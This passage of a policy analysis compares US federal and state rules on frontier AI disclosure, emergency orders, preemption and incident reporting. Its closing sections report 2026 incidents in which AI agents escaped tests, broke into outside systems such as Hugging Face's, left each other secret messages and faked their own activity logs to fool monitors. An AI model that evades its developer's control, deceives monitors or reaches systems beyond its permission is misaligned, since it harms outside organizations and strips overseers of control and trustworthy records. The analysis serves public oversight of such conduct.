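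A developer might argue that section 4(k) has its own penalty clause, which mentions only money, and that this specific remedy displaces the general one. This argument is stronger against fines than against injunctions. Section 4(j) also allows penalties of up to 1 million dollars a day for violating "this section", so a court would have to decide whether Congress meant that maximum or section 4(k)'s 10,000 dollars a day to apply to a missing filing. It might well choose the lower figure, which was written for that violation. An injunction doesn't conflict with section 4(k)'s fine, because a court can order a company to file and also fine it for the delay.

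The contents of the order are less certain. A judge could tell the company to file by a set date. Since the bill forbids operating without a statement, the judge could also order the company to stop until it files. But courts usually weigh the harm to both sides before granting an injunction, and a shutdown over missing paperwork might look excessive. The first order would probably be enough to make most companies file. A company that ignored it would be in contempt of court, and a shutdown would then be much easier to justify.

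The FRONTIER bill therefore comes closer than New York's act to what supporters of a filing condition want, but a company that missed a deadline would not automatically lose its right to operate. A government lawyer would first have to bring a case and persuade a judge.

### Emergency orders

Whether a developer files on time does not show whether its model is safe, and Section 8 of the bill deals with danger separately. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. An order could stop a model altogether or impose a narrower limit, such as closing one channel of access until the developer adds a safeguard.

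The process has two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before doing so, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the developer that chance promptly after issuing the order. The order lasts at most 45 days.

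The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. If the developer asks on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30, only five days remain before the provisional order expires.

To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force, with a written finding that the risk exists. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it when those conditions are met or the danger has passed. If the developer applies to have an order lifted, it must get an answer within 14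 days.

Except on constitutional grounds, a developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final one is issued, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for weeks before a judge reviewed it. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would then have exclusive jurisdiction. It could set aside the final order if the order was, for example, arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

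The penalties are much heavier than those for a missing filing, at up to 10 million dollars a day and up to ten years in prison for a person who wilfully violates an order. The government would also find it easier to get an injunction. Under Section 8, a court "shall" issue one, without the usual proof of irreparable harm, if someone has violated an order or is about to. Section 4(j) has no such provision for a missing filing.

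An independent verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours, so the Secretary would not have to discover the danger alone. A power of this kind has some support outside Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

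### The bill after the midterm elections

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported that in September Obernolte still thought it could be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December. The elections on 3 November changed the bill's prospects, with Democrats winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it expires and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

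The bill's July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the text's targets. Trahan has since started to rewrite the bill. Her outline, published on 19 November, would make federal law a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

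According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text at the end of November, so the wording of the registration and injunction clauses could still change.

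Even if federal law set only a minimum standard, it might still preempt New York's section 1428. The July bill requires more frequent renewal than New York does, sets a daily fine ten times as large, and allows for an injunction. If courts compared the two laws clause by clause, New York's filing condition could seem less protective. New York could respond that DIGIT may demand more information than the federal form would.

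Democrats will control both chambers, but their 56 senators fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode his veto. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the technology industry still wants one national rulebook in place of varying state laws. A bill that let stricter state laws survive would give the industry less reason to support it, but would be more acceptable to Democrats such as Representative Ted Lieu. He and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the June draft as a basis for "productive dialogue". The treatment of state laws has attracted more public argument than registration, and may decide whether the whole bill passes.

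### When a filing becomes a licence

The main objection to a filing condition is that officials could turn it into a licence without the legislature's approval. New York's section 1428 leaves room for this because it requires a statement to contain "all the information required by the office" as well as the items the section lists. DIGIT could begin by asking for names and addresses, later add a question about safety tests, and then treat a statement with an unsatisfactory answer as incomplete. The developer would have to choose between giving DIGIT the answer it wanted and operating unlawfully. The section sets no deadline for DIGIT to accept a statement and no procedure for appealing a refusal.

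A licence created this way would be worse than one a legislature created openly, because nobody would have set the standard a model must meet or given officials the staff and expertise to apply it. A company might also hesitate to criticize a regulator that could declare the company's next renewal incomplete.

Supporters can reply that careful drafting prevents most of this. The law can specify what the filing must contain, make it effective on receipt, and let officials demand corrections while the company continues to operate. The FRONTIER bill does some of this by listing what a disclosure statement must identify and leaving only the "form and manner" to the Under Secretary. It would also let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which involves a judgment on substance, but a company with a poor framework would face penalties or an injunction, not the loss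 of its registration.

Section 8 provides another safeguard, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only under that section. If the Commerce Department used a late renewal as a pretext to stop a model it considered that dangerous, the developer could sue. The safeguard would not apply if the real motive were a lesser concern, such as dislike of the company's politics.

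A filing that officials cannot reject on its merits identifies who is responsible for a model but does little to make the model safer. A developer could file a complete and accurate list of its owners and release a dangerous model on the same day. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary could respond with an emergency order. New York has no equivalent power, so the state would have to persuade a court to act under some other law.

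## The case for voluntary or minimal disclosure

Opponents of mandatory reporting argue that developers know far more about their models than a state office does, and already have strong reasons to find dangerous faults. They want governments to act against specific harms and otherwise leave companies free to experiment. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* sets out his view that experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, while narrow laws deal with abuses. In its *Statement for the Record*, submitted as testimony to Congress, the institute accepted that government can encourage transparency but opposed mandating it in a "rigid, overly prescriptive fashion", and wanted policy to focus on how systems perform rather than on the processes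 behind them.

Others in this camp think the laws regulate the wrong companies. Koonin (2026) argues in the Hoover Institution working paper *Regulating AI Development* that governments can feasibly regulate the use of AI within a country, but that traditional regulation is much weaker when applied to the development of more capable systems at the global frontier. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risk of frontier models.

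A bank or hospital can control how it uses a model, but it can't see what a developer's models do before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a testing environment, so regulating OpenAI's customers would not have prevented the attack.

### The campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denies states whose AI rules are deemed "onerous" part of the funding from a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

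The case for overriding state law rests partly on developers selling the same model everywhere. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, notes in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) that when states settle on a few legal frameworks, the strictest generally becomes the nationwide standard, as happened with data privacy. New York legislators can then set the rules for a company in Texas whose employees and customers cannot vote them out.

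But an executive order can't repeal a state law. States must give way to the Constitution, federal statutes, and regulations that a federal agency has the power to make. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days of the signing. The administration therefore has to rely on lawsuits, funding and federal agencies. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that federal law impliedly overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC had no such authority.

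Courts have had little chance to settle the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. As of June, the order had not displaced the states' framework for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

Congress could override state laws, which is called preemption, but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast). The House draft of June 2026 proposed three years of preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Even three years was too long for Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists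 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### What the White House Accord requires

The administration's alternative to state regulation is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

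The accord describes four layers of control for each company:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems;
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls independently;
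- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. For now, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, who reports to its board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the results or send them to the government, so outsiders might learn of a failure only from a leak or an accident.

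The accord provides no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", but it assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the federal committee that reviews foreign investment notes that the companies say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. He says a government lawyer would strike both words from a security agreement because nobody could prove a breach of a commitment worded that way.

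The accord ends more firmly, however, with a pledge that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires the controls, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that it could punish a signatory that breaks its public promise. Cato also likes that companies can choose an auditor without a government licensing scheme, and adds that if something went wrong, the audits would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

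The FTC would have to find out about the breach and then show that the company's statement was deceptive. A signatory that never hired an auditor would be a fairly easy case, but one that hired a lenient auditor could say it had kept its promise, because the accord sets no standard for the audit. California's law makes it easier to act on a broken promise, since a developer that departs from its published framework violates the statute directly.

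### Paying several times for the same report

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what sending safety reports to two or three states would cost.

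CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Ball, who opposes heavy regulation, thought the vast majority of that year's bills were harmless, though he found many more substantive ones in 2026. According to Keith, CCIA president Matt Schruers said at the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. This is a serious problem for companies that must obey both rules, but the frontier laws do not create it.

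The frontier laws overlap so much that complying with a second one should be fairly cheap. New York's rules on frameworks and model reports closely resemble California's. OpenAI has published a single Frontier Governance Framework designed to satisfy the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

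The objection is stronger for incident reports. A developer dealing with a break-in might have to notify New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days, through different offices and perhaps with different forms. The second notice may add no information, and it takes time from the people trying to contain the incident. The states could fix this themselves by accepting a common form.

### Trade secrets and security weaknesses

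A detailed safety report may reveal how a company trains its models or which attacks its safeguards fail to stop. Competitors could copy the methods, and hackers could exploit the weaknesses.

The state laws deal with much of this by allowing companies to redact public documents and by keeping incident reports and risk summaries confidential. But confidential records can still be stolen, and New York's DIGIT, a small new office, could attract spies because it will hold summaries from every large developer. It can reduce the risk by collecting only what it needs and inspecting the most sensitive details on the developer's premises.

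De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that under export-control rules the government published the thresholds for encryption and computing hardware but kept its methods of assessment classified. An AI law could likewise require companies to publish the capability that triggers extra safeguards without describing how to defeat those safeguards.

When companies decide what to disclose, they can withhold embarrassing facts as well as facts that would be dangerous to publish. For example, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

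### Rules that go out of date

The 10^26 threshold will cover more models as computing power gets cheaper. Only a handful of models exceeded it in mid-2026, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models would no longer be at the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

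*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should be written around large developers instead of particular models, much as financial regulation covers firms whose products change quickly. Developers now combine several models with other software and use extra computing power when those systems run, so the danger may not come from any single model's training. New York partly takes this approach by reserving its heavier duties for companies above a revenue threshold, though a company must still train a frontier model to be covered.

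The speed of change can also be used to argue for mandatory disclosure. John Bailey does so in *Regulating the Frontier*, a report he wrote in October 2026 for the American Enterprise Institute, which also published Howell's work. He says mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. A developer can revise its own framework when the technology changes, whereas a legislature would have to amend a technical standard.

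### Who can afford the paperwork

Compliance costs burden smaller companies more because much of the work is the same whatever a company earns. If a reporting programme cost $5 million a year, it would consume 1% of revenue at a developer earning $500 million and 0.01% at one earning $50 billion. Schruers told the panel that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

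New York, California and Illinois avoid the worst of this by exempting most companies altogether. A smaller developer that can pay to train a frontier model can probably afford the lighter duties it faces. A company just above the revenue threshold is a harder case, especially in Illinois, where it will have to pay for an annual audit from 2028.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Opponents could take this as a sign that the law protects the leading companies, though a company might equally endorse a law because it is good or costs little to comply with.

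### Writing for lawyers

When developers can be fined for a false or misleading sentence, their lawyers will want to check every sentence. An engineer might write that a model behaved strangely in a test and nobody knows why. After legal review, the developer might publish only that the model "met applicable release criteria", which could also be true but, unlike the engineer's sentence, would not help a regulator.

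This is a reasonable worry, and the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith only partly answers it. New York's confidential summaries are not much safer for the writer, since DIGIT may pass them to the attorney general, who can sue. But if the FTC can punish false promises under the accord, as Cato hopes, the companies' lawyers will read voluntary reports just as carefully. A state can get more useful reports by asking for test results, methods and the number of failures, which are harder to make vague than a general description of risk.

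### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, and it protects companies too. Courts generally allow states more readily to require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, such as a food's ingredients, than to make it express an opinion. Under the most demanding test, a state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

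A disclosure rule that appears to ask for facts can still require a company to give an opinion. If a state made social networks explain how they define extremism, for example, their answers would be positions in a political argument. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *My Senate Testimony About Platform Transparency* (2022) supported disclosure by online platforms but warned of constitutional pitfalls and predicted that getting the rules right would be slow and fiddly.

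Most frontier reports contain both facts and judgments.

| Report | What looks factual | What calls for judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure statement | Owners, addresses and contacts | Very little |
| Transparency report | Release date, languages, intended uses, role of outside evaluators | Summary of catastrophic risk |
| Incident report | What happened and when | Whether the event shows a materially higher risk |
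| Frontier AI framework | The procedures the company follows | Which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards are enough |
| Periodic report on internal models | Tests performed and their results | How serious the remaining risk is |

The disclosure statement should be the easiest to defend. The framework is harder to defend because a developer must publish it and explain its views on a disputed subject. According to Ball's *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional, a draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". A developer that shared this view could argue that the state was forcing it to treat the risk as real.

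A state could answer that it only requires the company to describe its own conduct. "We test for this capability before release" is a fact about the company, even if people disagree about whether the test is necessary. The laws also let developers choose their own thresholds, so the government doesn't dictate the conclusion. This answer seems good for procedures and test results, but weaker where a developer must say whether a risk is acceptable. If a court objected to requiring such judgments, legislators could keep the factual questions and move more of the judgments into confidential filings, which don't make the company address the public.

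### Voluntary reviews that companies cannot easily refuse

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. Anthropic called it "an important step", and OpenAI and Google also welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026).

The government soon acted much more forcefully. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Anthropic's suspension lasted nineteen days. De Mooy reports that the White House planned to keep the review framework secret.

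Ball concluded that the voluntary scheme was really a licensing system, and that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to pass. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, in a column that Instapundit reposted under the title *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, calls the informal review process risky for a wealthy laboratory and "impossible" for a startup that releases open models.

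These events weaken the case for having no statute. Without one, developers avoided some paperwork but depended on the goodwill of officials who had published no criteria. A short law with clear duties and a right of appeal might leave developers freer. Such a law need not require much public reporting, so someone could accept this argument and still favor minimal disclosure.

### Where the camp divides

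Some members still prefer self-regulation. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, wants AI leaders to find solutions within the industry instead of leaving the problem to politicians. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* agrees, and cites the law professor Aram Gavoor, who observes that companies regulate themselves partly to avoid government regulation. Self-regulation therefore depends on a credible threat of law. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn its four layers into law.

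Other members would accept a federal statute if it replaced the state statutes. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, writes for Cato that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it is "unifying" and preemptive. After the midterm elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an opening for a compromise. He argues that Democrats have a reason to keep any bill modest, because it has to survive a possible veto from a president who wants light regulation. Schruers also says that preemption is not an end in itself and that the industry wants one consistent standard.

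Ball is closer to the supporters of disclosure. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he rejects a licensing agency because it would concentrate too much power, but he also doubts that leaving AI alone will work. He wants private bodies to do much of the checking. He also thinks some people around the administration were wrong to treat state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic risk.

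OpenAI has moved further still. On 2 June 2026, it published a blueprint for a federal framework, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

The remaining dispute is over what a federal law would do to stricter state laws. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let Congress displace state law only on the specific matters that a strong federal scheme covers. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and would let courts resolve direct conflicts. If Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER bill keeps stricter state laws in force, companies would take on federal duties without the single set of rules that Londono and Schruers want in return.

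## What should be reported, and how often

The state laws and the FRONTIER bill require much the same documents on different schedules. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, which the law firm Davis Polk lists among the most notable differences between the two laws. Illinois also chose 72 hours, according to the National Law Review, and the July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER bill sets the same deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) requires summaries every three months, and the Assembly's later engrossed bill requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every year.

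| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every 3 months, or a schedule agreed with DIGIT | Every 3 months, or a schedule agreed with the agency | Every 3 months, or a schedule agreed with the Under Secretary |
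| Framework review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly |
| Audit of compliance | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly |
| Outside assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | None | None | None | At least every 6 months, for the very largest developers |
| Transparency report | At release or substantial modification | Same | Same | Same |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every 2 years, or on a change | Yearly, or on a change | Yearly, or on a change |

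California's duty to report every three months is the loosest of the four. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing, while the other three measures require the regulator to agree. A developer could call one summary a year reasonable, and the state would have to go to court to challenge it.

None of the four measures requires a developer to update a transparency report on a fixed date. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and in June users find that it can plan an attack, a capability the January tests missed. If the developer has not modified the model, it does not have to produce a new report. The FRONTIER bill defines a modification more broadly than the states do, as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. But a discovery about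 an unchanged model would still not count as a modification.

An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while an outside assessor checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The bill would require assessments only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The assessor would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to the final version before the government saw it.

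California has set standards for AI auditors and created a state registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 still does not require audits of frontier developers.

### An earlier plan for quarterly reports

The federal government tried to collect regular reports before any state did. An executive order by President Biden required developers to tell the government about their training of powerful models, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting reports every quarter.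 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

The states kept the 10^26 threshold and the three-month interval but changed what developers must report. Biden's order would have required developers to tell officials about a large training run while it was under way. Under the state laws, officials may first learn of a model when its developer sends a summary of an internal assessment or releases the model.

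### Who would use each piece of information

A report is worth requiring if somebody might make a different decision after reading it. Kolt and colleagues would give training plans and details of how a model works only to governments, because competitors could exploit them. They would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well as governments. They think a government recipient needs good information security, technical skill, the authority and staff to act, and independence. A small state office will struggle to have all four, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialized cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients of reports in their fields.

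Those agencies would make the most use of capability test results. If a model can help someone produce a dangerous pathogen, biosecurity officials can ask for more tests or tighter safeguards before release. They need more than the summary the laws require, because they can learn little from a score without knowing how hard the test was, which tools the model had, and whether the developer had switched its safeguards off. Illinois's amendment and the federal bill would require machine-readable summaries, which make results easier to compare, but only if developers run similar tests.

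A cybersecurity agency is also well suited to receive information on the security of model weights, because it could tell a developer which groups are trying to steal them and which defences have failed elsewhere. The public framework should describe these defences only in general terms, since a detailed list would help a thief. A confidential yearly report would probably be enough for routine matters, with an immediate report of any intrusion.

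Legislators have the strongest interest in how far AI systems are automating AI research, because it affects how much time they have to pass new laws. None of the measures in the table requires a separate report on this, but Lau and colleagues describe a reworked FRONTIER bill that would. A useful report would give the share of research work that AI systems do without a person checking it, and the time between successive models. A single percentage could mislead, because a company might automate most of its routine coding while people still made every important decision.

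Information on computing resources helps a regulator identify companies that are about to become frontier developers. New York's definition covers a company as soon as it starts training a large enough model, but a company below the revenue threshold may have nothing to file until it releases the model or has an incident, so DIGIT might not know it exists. A short notice before a very large training run would address this better than a quarterly count of chips, and would reveal less about the company's plans.

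Ownership matters to investigators and to officials who screen foreign investment. It changes rarely, so a yearly confirmation and prompt notice of any changes should be enough. Financial information has a narrower use. Officials might need it to judge whether a developer could pay a large fine, or keep guarding its weights if investors stopped funding it. The laws use revenue to determine which developers are covered, but they do not require reports on cash, debts or insurance. A confidential yearly statement would provide this information, with an extra notice if the company expected to run out of money. Publicly traded companies already publish most of these details.

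Some of this information may never reach the people who could use it. New York's regulator can share summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models with other government bodies. California and Illinois list the documents their officials may share, which include incident reports but not these summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find this confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. The European AI Office will soon collect similar information under the EU AI Act, which allows the European Commission to share it with countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

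### Models that never leave the company

Using a model internally or giving it to an outside tester doesn't count as deployment, so neither requires a transparency report. A developer could therefore train a model, have outsiders evaluate it and use it internally for a year without publishing anything about it.

Arnold and Llerena expect this gap to grow. Developers will probably be the first and most skilled users of their own models, and their internal models will usually be more capable than the ones they sell. Developers may also run these internal models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing for dangerous abilities. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

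A model that can reach the internet from inside the laboratory can harm outsiders before the company sells it. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but still had to deal with the break-in that resulted. The objection that a company's research is its own business until it sells something therefore doesn't apply to such a model, though it works for most products, which can't harm the public before they are sold.

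The quarterly summaries do not fill this gap, because they cover only the assessments a developer has made. If one developer assesses its internal models ten times in a quarter and reports two worrying results, while another makes no assessments and sends nothing, the second looks better. It may also have complied, unless its own framework promised an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company in this position has a reason to skip assessments or do them less carefully, and they recommend minimum requirements.

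A minimum report could be short. For each internal model more capable than any it has released, the developer would state what the model can do, who and what has access to it, which safeguards are off, how the developer monitors it, and what has gone wrong since the last report. The developer would send this confidentially, as it already does with summaries in California. The state's Cybersecurity Integration Center receives those summaries, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

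### The incident definitions and the events of 2026

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and two of those three require death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER bill keeps the four categories but removes the words about death and injury, so any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any "loss of control" would count.

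Several AI systems broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the incidents can still be used to compare what each wording would have required.

| Event | When the public learned of it | State definition | FRONTIER definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Arguable, but California said no | Yes, with a report due by 23 July at the latest |
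| Anthropic models breach three organizations, in tests dating back to April | 30 July | Probably not | Arguable, with a report due 72 hours after Anthropic knew enough |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | September | Probably not | Probably, with a report due 72 hours after OpenAI knew enough |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without outside help, and KQED reports that days passed before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and announced it the next day.

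Since nobody was injured, a report under the state definition would have depended on the fourth category. That category applies when a model deceives its developer, the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and the catastrophic risk is materially higher.

Arnold and Llerena examined these parts in July and found each uncertain. They could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had just used every available means of solving the task. The second part was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. They thought the third part was the hardest, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk, but this attack had done little damage compared with the fifty casualties or billion dollars in the definition.

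Later evidence strengthens the case on the first part. Mission Local reported that an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear example of deceiving a monitor. The third part is still open to dispute. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk names both kinds of conduct. But a company's lawyer could argue that a break-in at one firm falls far short of a catastrophe.

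California officials took the narrower view at a hearing on 10 August, more than two weeks before METR published its findings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said there that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when the legislature passed the law. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

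If OpenAI learned of the attack on 20 July, even a broad definition would not have required it to tell the government any sooner than its own announcement did, because the 72 hours would have ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. The definition matters more for the earlier events. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a months-long breakout before the hack. If OpenAI's staff knew enough in May to reasonably believe they had lost control of a model, the federal wording would have required a report well before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could then have asked what OpenAI was doing to contain its agents, though this might not have prevented the attack. Under the state definition, they had no report to prompt those questions.

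Anthropic's case shows that removing the words about injury would still leave a gap. Its models broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic could argue that it never lost control of the models, because people had set up the tests wrongly and the models had attacked the targets presented to them. The FRONTIER bill does not define "loss of control", so the argument might succeed despite the breaches.

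The third event came to light through journalists when Reuters, in early September, linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. Meta also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorized access to another organization. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents either.

A simpler test would be based on what happened to the outsider. A developer would have to report any case in which its model entered someone else's computer system without permission, whatever the model was trying to do and whoever made the mistake. This would avoid arguments about deception and control, which are hard to settle without the information a report is supposed to provide. It would have covered the breaches at Hugging Face, the German website and the organizations that Anthropic's and Meta's models entered.

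The argument for a high threshold is that officials could miss serious reports among many trivial ones. The FRONTIER bill has some of this problem, since "unauthorized access" to weights could include an employee opening the wrong folder. A minimum level of seriousness would fix that. But requiring an injury sets the threshold much too high, because officials would hear about a death or a disaster anyway. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the states require very little information in each report, so they can reasonably require reports more often.

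Governor Newsom has accepted part of this criticism. In September he ordered two state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state published its recommendations on 18 November, and they include ongoing oversight requirements for developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

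### What an incident report should contain

SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could fit all of this into a paragraph. The report doesn't have to say when the developer discovered the incident, even though the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. Without that date, an official can't tell from the report whether it arrived on time.

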